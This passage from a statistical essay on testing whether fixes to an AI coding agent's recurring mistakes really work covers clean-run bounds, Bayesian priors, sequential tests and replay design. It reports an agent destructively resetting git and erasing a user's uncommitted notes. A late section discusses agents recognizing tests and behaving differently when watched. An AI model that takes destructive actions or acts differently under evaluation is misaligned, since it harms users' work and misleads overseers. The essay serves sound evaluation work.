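Solving for *E*(*n*) gives (*E*(*n* − 1) + 1)/(1 − *p*). Starting from *E*(0) = 0 and applying this *n* times produces a geometric series, which adds up to:

*E*(*n*) = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*

An agent with an error rate of 1% needs an average of ((0.99)⁻²⁹⁹ − 1)/0.01, or about 1,900, opportunities to complete a clean run of 299. It fails about 19 times along the way. Its full record shows an error rate of 1%, but an owner who looks only at the last 299 opportunities will conclude that the rate is below 1%. The rule protects better against worse agents. One with an error rate of 2% would need about 21,000 opportunities on average.

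The bound fails here because the owner calculates it only after a long enough clean run. Quigley and Revie raise this objection to zero-failure bounds in general. If people use the formula only when the record is clean, they know the answer for any given *n* in advance, and it may no longer be meaningful as a confidence statement. An owner who waits for a clean run of 299 will get "below 1%" every time, whatever the agent's true error rate.

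Scholz shows that someone who decides beforehand to count until the first failure can use the length of that first run in the usual formula. It becomes a problem if the owner throws away the first run because it was too short and waits for a longer one.

Even if the owner changed something after the failure, restarting the count can make a useless correction look like a fix. Suppose the owner rewords the rule after every failure and none of the wordings has any effect. Each has a 5% chance of reaching 299 by luck, so on average about the twentieth wording will pass. The owner will probably believe that this wording solved the problem and may copy it into other projects. To guard against this, the owner should keep all the earlier runs and failures on record and count how many corrections they have tried.

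### Judging many corrections at once

The same thing happens when an owner watches many corrections at once. Suppose an agent has 100 known mistakes, each with an error rate of 1%, and none of the corrections works. Each mistake has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or 4.95%, of not recurring in 299 opportunities. About five will therefore pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A single repository can produce a list this long in a few weeks, as with the ledger of 118 failures described earlier.

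Five wrong passes in 100 may be acceptable if each takes a few minutes to repair. They are a bigger problem if the owner wants to claim that *every* mistake that passed now has a rate below 1%.

The standard remedy is to divide the 5% allowance for error among the corrections. With 100 of them, each gets 0.05%. The chance that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound, so the total chance of a wrong pass stays at or below 5%. This holds even if the mistakes tend to occur together. It costs less than one might expect:

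| Corrections judged together | Clean run needed for each, to rule out 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 100 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 986 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of corrections adds about 229 opportunities to the clean run each correction needs, because the required length depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The count of corrections has to include every one the owner watched, including those that failed.

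Systems that let agents choose their own lessons often face this problem because they may test many candidates. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) calculates three bounds for each candidate lesson, covering how much it helps on the target tasks, how often attempts to refute it succeed, and how much it harms other work. It divides the error allowance across all the candidates so that all the bounds hold at the same time. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also uses a union bound to combine exact one-sided limits, for agents that repeatedly measure their improvements on the same benchmark.

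Adding up separate bounds can also give a needlessly high bound on the total risk. Suppose each of 300 opportunities could have shown any of ten mistakes, and none occurred. Each mistake has a bound of 1%, and adding these gives 10%. But all 300 opportunities were free of all ten mistakes, so the bound on the combined rate is just 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. An owner who wants the total risk should count all the failures together from the start.

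### The assumptions behind the formula

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability. It also requires that someone sees every failure. Real agents can break all of these conditions.

The error rate has to stay the same throughout the run because the derivation uses the same factor, 1 − *p*, for every opportunity. If a provider replaced the model in the third week, the earlier results came from a different agent. A change in the agent's tasks can also shift the rate, even if the agent stays the same.

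Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the opportunities are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances at the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) names this as a key assumption of its reliability measure and notes that it suits benchmarks, where the system commonly resets between tasks. But an agent that handles five broken git states in one long session doesn't reset between them. If it gets the first one right, it may repeat the same commands for the other four, in which case the owner learns less than they would from five independent successes.

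In the git example, 299 clean replays of the original incident would show that the agent rarely fails in that situation, but much less about how it handles other broken git states. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) draws a related distinction between the variation in an agent's behavior when it repeats a task and the uncertainty in its overall score.

Finally, a failure that nobody notices counts as a success. If the owner notices only half of the resets, 299 apparently clean opportunities rule out error rates above 2%, twice the limit in the table.

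## How much do the old error rate and prior belief matter?

A clean run is evidence that a correction worked only if the mistake would probably have come back without it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake once in 200 opportunities, its owner adds a rule against it, and the next 30 opportunities are clean. Even if the rule does nothing, a clean run of that length will happen 86% of the time (0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86). If the old rate were one in ten, the same run would happen by luck only 4% of the time, so it would be good evidence that something had changed.

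The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% in both cases. It uses only the opportunities since the correction, so it can't show whether the error rate has fallen.

### Comparing the clean run with the failures before it

Most owners don't know the old error rate. They know the mistake happened, say, one or three times before they corrected it, and with a decent log they can count how many opportunities the agent had to make the mistake before the correction. These two counts are enough for a comparison that doesn't require knowing the old rate.

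Let *k* be the number of failures before the correction, *m* the number of opportunities over which they occurred, and *n* the length of the clean run since. If the correction changed nothing, all *m* + *n* opportunities were alike, and each failure was equally likely to fall on any of them. A given failure therefore had a chance of *m*/(*m* + *n*) of coming before the correction, and the chance that all *k* of them did is:

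(*m*/(*m* + *n*))ᵏ

This is a close approximation as long as failures are rare. It also works if the owner made the correction right after the last failure, so that *m* is the wait for *k* failures. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives *n* = *m* × (20^(1/*k*) − 1):

| Failures before the correction | Clean run needed, as a multiple of *m* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
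| 5 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.28 |

Suppose the hard reset in the git owner's log happened at the 40th opportunity. Without any rule, the clean run of 20 since then would have had a 40/60, or 67%, chance of happening. To bring that chance down to 5%, the owner needs a clean run of 760, which would take more than three years at 20 opportunities a month. If the agent had instead failed 12 times in 480 opportunities, the same average rate, a clean run of 137 would be enough. A single failure is weak evidence of how often the agent fails, because it may have come unusually early.

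Prior assumptions can change the answer a lot when there is only one failure. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) derives almost the same formula but treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, which makes the exponent *k* + 1. With one earlier failure, the clean run needs to be only 3.5 times as long as the wait, not 19 times. The assumption gives a lot of weight to high failure rates, so a long clean run is more surprising. With 12 failures the two versions nearly agree, at 0.26 times the wait with this assumption and 0.28 without it.

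### Corrections made after a bad patch

People usually correct an agent just after it has done badly, and this alone makes corrections look effective. Suppose an agent can make 100 different mistakes, each with an error rate of 1% and 100 opportunities a month. Each mistake happens once a month on average, but in any given month about eight of them will happen three or more times by chance. The owner writes rules against those eight, and the rules have no effect. Those mistakes happened an average of 3.3 times each in the month before the rules, and they will happen about once each in the month after. The owner sees a drop of 70%, and about three of the eight mistakes don't happen at all that month.

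Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It probably explains part of why plain retrying worked in Kansal and colleagues' experiment, which included only tasks the agent had already failed, some of them through bad luck.

The comparison with past failures makes the required clean run too short if the owner starts counting opportunities at the beginning of a cluster of failures. Three failures in 20 opportunities give a required clean run of only 35, which an agent with a steady error rate of 1% has a 70% chance of completing. If those three failures were the only ones in 300 opportunities, *m* is 300 and the owner needs a clean run of 515. It is safest to count from a date unrelated to the failures, such as the day logging began.

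### The chance that the correction did nothing

To calculate the probability that the correction worked, which none of these figures measures, the owner has to start with a *prior*, the probability they gave each explanation before seeing the clean run. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with how likely the run would be if each explanation were true.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 70% chance that the correction removed the mistake completely and a 30% chance that it did nothing, leaving an old error rate of 2%. The 70% is a guess, though it is close to the share of repairs that lasted with stored adapters in the repeated-task experiment. If the correction worked, 50 clean opportunities were certain. If it did nothing, they had a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%. The chance that the mistake is not fixed is therefore:

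(0.3 × 0.364) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.364) = 13.5%

After 150 clean opportunities it is 2.0%. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Old error rate | 70% prior, 50 clean | 70% prior, 150 clean | 30% prior, 50 clean | 30% prior, 150 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 45.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.5% | 25.0% | 16.8% | 64.5% | 52.4% |

An optimist and a pessimist about the fix will soon agree if the mistake used to be frequent, but if it was rare, even 150 opportunities without a repeat will change their beliefs only slightly.

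The calculation also leaves out the possibility of a partial fix. Suppose the owner splits the 70% equally between a full fix and a partial one that lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.2%. An agent with a partial fix would get through 150 opportunities without repeating the mistake 74% of the time. After such a run, the chance of no fix is 2.3%, the chance of a partial fix is 41.6% and the chance of a full fix is 56.1%. The owner can be fairly sure that the correction helped, but has learned almost nothing about whether the fix is full or partial. A clean run must reach 1,497 opportunities before it is 20 times as likely under a full fix as under a partial one. The difference matters if the agent will be in use for long, because at an error rate of 0.2% it has an 86% chance of repeating the mistake at least once in the next 1,000 opportunities.

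### Priors that cover every error rate

An error rate can take any value from 0 to 1, so statisticians often use a prior that covers the whole range, usually a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. As Winkler and colleagues explain, this prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* opportunities. A run of *n* opportunities without a failure adds *n* to *b*, and the estimated chance of failure at the next opportunity becomes *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

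Two common priors for someone with no information are the uniform prior, which treats all error rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. They give different results for the git owner's clean run:

| Prior | Estimate after *n* clean | Estimate for *n* = 20 | 95% upper bound for *n* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (*a* = *b* = 1) | 1/(*n* + 2) | 4.5% | 13.3% |
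| Jeffreys (*a* = *b* = 0.5) | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 2.4% | 9.0% |

For longer runs, the Jeffreys bound is about 1.9/*n*, well below the rule of three's 3/*n*. Tuyl and colleagues found that among the common "no information" priors, only the uniform prior and Zellner's agree with that rule. Winkler and colleagues show that making *a* and *b* small enough brings the bound as close to zero as one likes. They also note that all these symmetric priors give a 50% chance to error rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a contrast agent or a working coding agent.

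Software engineers have faced the same problem. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for estimating how likely a program is to fail after it has passed every random test. The formulas combine the test results with a prior and with information about how often each kind of input occurs, so testers can revise the estimate if they change their assumptions about those frequencies.

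A prior based on real knowledge can narrow the estimate a lot, but some of the narrowing may come from the shape of the curve chosen for the prior. For the new contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean at the old agent's risk, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. A Beta curve with *a* = 0.042 and *b* = 27.96 fits those figures. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Yet even at the old agent's risk, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time. The estimate fell to a seventh of its starting value mainly because this curve puts a probability of about two thirds on a risk below one in a million. Someone who accepted the mean and the 95% limit might not accept that probability.

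A prior that looks cautious can still lead to overconfidence. An owner might reuse their beliefs about the uncorrected agent as the prior for the corrected one, reasoning that the correction can only have helped. According to Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, this gives optimistic predictions even when the new system is certain to be better than the old one. For example, suppose there was a 50% chance that the old agent never made the mistake and a 50% chance that it made it at 10% of opportunities, and that the correction lowers the 10% rate to 1%. After 50 clean opportunities, the old beliefs put the chance of failure at the next one at 0.05%, because an agent with a 10% rate would almost certainly have failed by then. The correct figure is 0.38%, about seven times as high, because an agent with a 1% rate could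 easily have gone 50 opportunities without failing.

Owners who don't want to guess how much a correction helped can assume it did nothing and count the earlier failures against the agent. Littlewood and Wright do this for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. With a uniform prior, the software must pass 4,602 tests in a row to show with 99% probability that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If it fails on test 1,000 and engineers repair the fault, Littlewood and Wright would require it to pass another 5,635 in a row, rather than another 4,602, because an early failure suggests the software as a whole is less reliable and nobody knows how much of the risk the repair removed. They acknowledge that even this isn't fully cautious, since a repair can introduce a worse fault.

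### Stating only part of a prior

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the parts of a prior they can defend, then reports the worst result given by any prior that fits those parts.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who states only a limit on the failure probability and how confident they are in it. Suppose an owner is 99% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%. There is a 1% chance that the owner is wrong, and in that case the error rate could be as high as 100%. The chance of failure at the next opportunity could therefore be as high as 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the stated limit.

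*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) extends this approach to clean runs. The assessor states only the probability that the software has no relevant faults, so that its error rate is exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single error rate, *q*. The worst *q* is an intermediate value, because the clean run nearly rules out a high rate and a tiny rate would do little future harm.

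For an owner who gives the correction a 70% chance of being complete, let *x* be the probability that an agent with error rate *q* would get through the clean run. The chance that the next run of the same length will also be clean is:

(0.7 + 0.3*x*²) / (0.7 + 0.3*x*)

This probability is smallest, at 91.1%, when *x* is 0.456, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.6% for a run of 50. The owner can therefore be at least 91% sure that the next 50 opportunities will all be clean, without knowing the old rate. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a fleet of cars that has gone a year without a safety system failing. If the prior probability of no faults was 50%, the chance of another clean year is above 80%, and if it was 90%, the chance is above 95%. The guarantee weakens for longer periods and eventually falls back to the prior, because a clean year is weak evidence about the next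 hundred.

A uniform prior can be misleading here. Suppose the owner keeps the 70% but assumes that, if the correction is incomplete, all error rates are equally likely. Then 50 clean opportunities almost rule out an incomplete correction, and the predicted chance of another 50 rises to 99.6%. This happens even though the assumption looks pessimistic, with an average error rate of 50% if the correction is incomplete.

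### The probability of perfection

The 70% in that calculation is what reliability engineers call a *probability of perfection*. "Perfect" here means only that the system will never have the failure in question. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) explains why a probability of perfection can be more useful than a very low failure rate. For a 99% chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure, a system needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand. For 10,000 demands, it needs about 1 in a million. But someone who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least that sure it will get through any number of demands without a failure.

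Evidence that a program is perfect also differs from evidence that it rarely fails. It is hard to believe that a complicated program fails exactly once in a billion uses, but the designers of a very simple program may have got it entirely right. In the git example, this reasoning could apply to a file permission or a short, thoroughly checked hook, but not to a written rule, because the model may ignore it.

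Zhao and colleagues also interpret the probability of perfection as the fraction of perfect programs among all those a given team and method could produce for a given problem. An owner could think of their hooks in the same way and look at how earlier ones turned out. But the owner can only observe that those hooks have worked so far, not that they are perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest replacing a failure rate of exactly zero with one very close to zero.

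A single failure disproves perfection, and because the prior belief specifies so little else, the worst-case answer then gives no useful assurance. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic. If a design fault causes a failure in a product thought to be immune to such faults, people normally withdraw the product and reconsider the whole argument.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case more generally. The assessor can divide the possible error rates into any number of ranges and give a probability for each, and the record can include failures. As the assessor adds ranges, the result approaches the one a fully specified prior would give.

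Salako and Muhammad's results show that the number of clean demands needed can depend heavily on the shape of the prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to very low, low and all other error rates. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the same claim required between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands, depending on where they drew the line between the ranges. The detailed shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had argued for, had in effect supplied around nine tenths of the evidence.

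They also found that after one failure, some claims can't be supported by the next clean run, however long it is. Suppose the assessor's "low" range extends up to an error rate of 0.1%. In the worst case, the true rate is 0.1% and the chance of 46 clean demands is 95.5%. No amount of further testing can then support a claim that this chance is 99%, so the assessor needs other evidence that the error rate is lower.

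### Disputes over priors and worst cases

Many people distrust priors because they are opinions, and Strigini and Povyakalo agree that expert judgment is often poor. They think people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts rarely get that feedback. But classical methods don't avoid the problem entirely. Littlewood and Wright show that the classical answer to their reactor problem is 4,603 tests, one more than with a uniform prior, so anyone who accepts it is acting much as if they held that prior. Owners of agents may be better placed than reactor engineers to judge probabilities well, because they make many corrections and see some of them fail within days. If they write down how likely they think each correction is to work, they can check later whether their 70% guesses came true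 about 70% of the time.

Winkler and colleagues object to using worst cases and argue that people should be candid about what they know, because a number that is conservative for one purpose can be risky for another, as with the newborn's test result. Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers this objection by finding the worst case separately for each claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another, which is a reason not to reuse a prior from one calculation in another.

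A worst case can also be too pessimistic to be useful, as Strigini and Povyakalo admit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, argues that limited prior knowledge is enough for useful conservative claims. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) says that for extremely demanding targets, other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. Modest beliefs do help, but only a little. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Their assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is very low in each season and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. With those beliefs, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones.

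Conservative methods can still be too optimistic, because their worst case covers only the doubts that the assessor has included. Most of them assume that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead allowed a 5% chance that successes tend to follow successes. The assessor's worst-case confidence that the software met its target rose at first as clean tests accumulated, then fell toward zero. In the extreme case, every result copies the first, so unreliable software that passes once will always pass. Good software with a small but real failure rate would eventually fail, so a very long clean run begins to suggest that the results are dependent. Salako and Zhao note that this dependence could have ordinary causes, such as tests that are too easy or a checker that misses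 failures. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor also allows for a zero failure rate.

The git owner can include a doubt like this in the simple calculation. Suppose that 5 percentage points of the original 30% chance that the mistake isn't fixed cover the case where the log would never show a repeat. After 150 clean opportunities, the chance that the mistake isn't fixed is then 8.1% instead of 2.0%, and no clean run can bring it below 6.7%. To lower it further, the owner has to test the log, for example by deliberately erasing uncommitted text in a spare folder and checking that the log records it.

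A record that does contain failures can also mislead if it lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examined software that decides whether a car should intervene, using records that didn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Even cautious attempts to use such records could produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. A hook that blocks destructive commands can fail in the same two ways, so its log should record harmless commands it blocked separately from harmful ones it let through.

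## How should a test of a fix be designed?

At 20 opportunities a month, the git owner would need 15 months to see 299 in a row without the mistake. Instead of waiting, the owner can put the agent into the same situation several hundred times in disposable copies of the folder. This is called a *demonstration test* if the owner sets the number of trials and the pass mark before starting.

Ordinary use shows how the agent behaves in real conditions, but failures there do real damage. The owner also cannot control when the agent gets a chance to repeat the mistake, and may be tempted to stop counting when the results look good. A demonstration test avoids these problems, but it shows only how the agent behaves in the situations the owner thought to include. *Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter from a defence engineering manual, therefore makes it a basic principle that test conditions should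 represent operational use.

### Length, pass mark and the two risks

The simplest plan allows no failures. Its length comes from solving the earlier clean-run equation for *n*:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

*C* is the confidence level and *R* is the required reliability, the share of opportunities without the mistake. For an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the formula gives 299, as before.

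The test can pass an agent that isn't fixed or fail one that is fixed well enough. Engineers call the chance of the first error the *consumer's risk* and the chance of the second the *producer's risk*. The formula controls only the consumer's risk. According to the chapter *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, bringing both risks to zero would take an infinitely long test.

An *operating characteristic curve* gives the chance of passing for every possible true error rate. For the zero-failure plan, this is (1 − *p*)²⁹⁹. The table also includes two longer plans with the same 5% consumer's risk at an error rate of 1%:

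| True error rate | 299 trials, no failures allowed | 473 trials, 1 allowed | 628 trials, 2 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still fails the 299-trial plan about a quarter of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a rate of about 0.035%, or 1/28 of the limit. For the same chance of passing, it needs a rate of 0.11% if the plan allows one failure and 0.18% if it allows two.

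For an agent that repeats the mistake in 0.1% of trials, switching from the 299-trial plan to the 473-trial plan lowers the chance of a wrongful fail from 26% to 8%. The extra 174 trials are worth running if a wrongful fail, including the needless rework it causes, costs more than about 1,000 trials. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts complex runs on leading models at $5 to $15 each, but its own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, about three cents each. At three cents a trial, the threshold is about $30, so the longer plan is an easy choice. The shorter plan makes more sense for a fix that should either work completely or not at all, such as a file permission, because even one failure would show that it is faulty.

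The owner has to choose the plan before the first trial. Suppose they start with 299 trials, see one failure, and decide to continue to 473 with one failure allowed. An agent with a 1% error rate can now pass at either point, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the owner is also willing to continue to 628 trials after a second failure, that chance reaches 9.3%. An owner who sees one failure in 299 trials can honestly report a new upper bound of 1.6% on the error rate. The documentation for reliability, the Python package from the LED example, recommends either recalculating the bound this way or using a sequential test.

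### Deciding after every trial

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* lets the owner check the results after every trial. The owner chooses an acceptable error rate, say 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, say 1%, and tracks how many times as likely the results so far are at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. This ratio starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.

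If α is the producer's risk and β the consumer's risk, the agent passes when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), fails when it reaches (1 − β)/α, and otherwise faces another trial. With both risks at 5%, these boundaries are 1/19 and 19, which gives the following rules:

| Failures so far | Agent passes at trial | Agent fails if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | – |
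| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |

Suppose the agent erases the notes at trial 120. The ratio jumps to about 3.4, which is between the boundaries, so the test continues. A second failure by trial 185 would end it. If there are no more failures, the agent passes at trial 581.

With these settings, the test has almost the same risks as the 628-trial plan. For an agent with an error rate of 0.1%, it takes a little over 400 trials on average, about a third fewer than the fixed plan. For an agent with a rate of 1%, it takes about 250, only slightly fewer than the fixed plan's average of about 290, because the fixed plan can stop at the third failure. Bhardwaj reports a much larger saving of 78% across three agent scenarios, so the benefit depends on which rates the test has to separate and what it is compared with.

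A sequential test has no natural maximum length, so the owner needs to set a cutoff and budget for a test that runs that long. It also isn't designed to estimate the error rate, so an owner who wants an estimate as well as a verdict should use a fixed plan.

### What military testing adds

Armed forces have used such plans for decades to decide whether to accept electronic equipment. The plans were in a military standard until its 1986 revision, *MIL-STD-781D*, moved them to a companion handbook. The later edition of that handbook, MIL-HDBK-781A, is the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production*. It credits the sequential method to Wald and Benjamin Epstein. The handbook is for guidance only, so contracts can't cite it as a requirement.

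The handbook measures reliability by the average time between failures. In one example, 500 hours is unacceptable, 1,000 hours is acceptable and both risks are 20%. The test lasts 3,900 hours and allows five failures. For an agent with a 1% limit on its error rate, the equivalent is about 780 trials with five failures allowed. This plan accepts much higher risks than the 299-trial plan, but it can distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, whereas the 299-trial plan fails most agents at 0.5%. The six main sequential plans in the handbook have risks of 11% to 23%, and two short ones for programs with little time have risks of around 30%. The usual 5% consumer's risk is a convention, and an owner with good backups could reasonably choose a higher one.

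One test in the Department of Defense handbook closely resembles what agent owners do informally when they wait for a good stretch after each failure. Equipment passes if it completes a failure-free period anywhere within a window twice as long, so it can fail early and still pass. With the recommended settings, equipment that just meets the required average has a 98% chance of passing. But by the same formula, equipment that fails ten times as often still passes about 37% of the time. The handbook offers this test for production units of a design that has already passed a stricter one, whereas agent owners usually have no stricter test to rely on.

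Two of the handbook's rules for counting failures also suit agents. The parties should agree on what counts as a failure before the test starts, and they shouldn't disregard a failure just because they can't reproduce it. Agent failures are often hard to reproduce, so without the second rule an owner could dismiss almost any of them.

### Building the replays

A replay needs more than the original request. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that in a system of several agents, whether a particular failure appears depends on what happened earlier in the run as well as on the task. The git owner should therefore restore the conversation, the instruction files, the half-finished git operation and the uncommitted notes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a strict way to do this. The software repeats the recorded actions and discards the replay if any result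 differs from the record. If every result matches, the agent continues with a new random seed and no added messages. To test a correction, the replay must also start early enough for the correction to matter, so a rule about choosing safer commands has to be tested from a point before the agent settles on a hard reset.

The owner should test variations of the original incident, because it is only one situation. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from an explanation of why an agent failed and build "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. They tested 119 explanations this way. The error appeared in none of the siblings for 48 explanations, and in at least two thirds of the siblings for only 20. Many of the 48 explanations may have been wrong or too specific to the first task. But the search used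 only three runs per task, and an error that happens in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of not appearing in any of the nine runs of three siblings.

The git owner could change which operation got stuck, how the user asks for help, which files hold the unsaved text, and how long the session has been running. Some replays should run after compaction, when the rule may no longer be in the agent's context.

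Testing a fix on many variants of a situation is more useful than repeating a few of them. *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) ran coding agents five times on each of 101 tasks. The best agent had a mean score of 68.5%. If every run had the same independent chance of success, that agent would have solved about 15% of the tasks all five times. It actually solved 49.5% of them all five times, because it was more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) likewise found that repeated runs systematically violate the assumption of independent, identical trials. In an extreme case, an agent might always fail in 1% of situations and never in the rest. A random set of 30 variants would then include none of the bad situations 74% of the time, and running each variant ten times wouldn't help. With 299 random variants, the chance of missing them all falls to the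 intended 5%.

Agent research commonly uses three to five runs per task, which is enough to compare average scores over many tasks but shows very little about a single rare mistake. After five clean runs, the upper bound on the mistake's rate is still 45%.

Each replay also needs a reliable check of the result. Huang and colleagues screened their generated tasks with software and a separate AI reviewer, which together rejected 987 candidates in 1,451 rounds of building. The problem the reviewer found most often was a shortcut that earned a pass without doing the work. In the git test, the check should compare the unsaved text before and after, not search for a particular command. It should also require that the git operation is no longer stuck, because an agent that does nothing would keep the text safe too. It helps to try the check first on cases with known answers. *Structural Baselines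 Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) required its replay method to reproduce a benchmark's own scoring on complete runs, and left out an airline domain where the method didn't.

### Running the same replays without the correction

The test also needs a *control arm*, a group of runs with the correction removed, to show that the replays still trigger the mistake. Both arms should use the same model version and run during the same period, ideally in mixed order, so that an update from the provider can't affect only one of them.

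Even failures that look repeatable can disappear without a fix. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave agents simulated office work for an online shop. They retried 124 failures, and 78 met their standard of failing at least two attempts out of three. Five times for each of these 78, they restored the run to a point just before an irreversible action, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue. Only 62 still failed at least four times out of five. Testing on the other 16 would have made many useless corrections look effective.

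The control arm can be much smaller than the main one if the replays trigger the mistake often. When the uncorrected agent fails one replay in five, 14 control runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and 30 have a 96% chance of producing at least three. The git owner could decide in advance to run 299 replays with the rule and 30 without it. The agent passes if it loses no text in the 299 replays, but the result counts only if it loses text in at least three of the 30. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays of the git incident wouldn't meet this condition because the agent didn't attempt the reset in any of the three runs without the hook.

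Detecting a small difference between the arms takes a very large number of runs. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, calculated how often a cautious statistical rule could identify the best of several recovery actions. When success rates differed by 40 percentage points, the rule identified the best action 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action. When they differed by 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs. If the uncorrected agent fails only a few replays in a hundred, making the replays closer to the original failure will usually help the owner more than adding runs.

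A large improvement in a small test can leave a lot of doubt about the remaining error rate. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) caused the same tool faults with and without a fix. For timeouts, automatic retrying raised the weakest agent's score from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. If retrying had no effect, all seven failures would fall in the runs without it only about 0.2% of the time, so the fix almost certainly helped. But ten clean trials are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. When the tool returned out-of-date information, the same agent stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 whichever fix they tried.

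### Missing triggers and recognizable tests

If the control arm never fails, the replays have lost whatever caused the mistake. If it fails sometimes, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose it fails in 30% of replays. The agent might have a 30% chance of failing in every replay, or it might always fail in the 30% that contain some subtle trigger, such as a warning message that the owner copied into only some of the variants. In the second case, only about 90 of the 299 main trials tested the correction, and the upper bound on the failure rate in those situations is 3.3% instead of 1%. Running a few control variants several times each would help distinguish the two cases. If the same variants fail every time, the owner should find out what they have in common and build more of them.

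The agent may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. A replay folder might contain files called `test1.txt`, a history with only one commit, or notes that nobody would mind losing. A model that notices this could be more careful than usual, or could decide that the notes don't matter and delete them. Extra care would make the agent look better than it is. Suppose this care prevented the mistake in half the replays, with or without the rule. The other half would still produce failures in the control arm, so the test would appear to work. But only about 150 of the main trials would be informative, and the bound would be 2%.

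The owner can reduce this problem by making replays from copies of real folders and sessions, with private data replaced by equally realistic text. They can also ask another model to pick out the replays from a mixture of replays and ordinary sessions. If it does no better than chance, the replays probably contain no obvious clues, although the agent might notice something the other model missed. Reading the agent's written reasoning for mentions of a test also helps, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

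## How does the wait depend on how often the situation arises?

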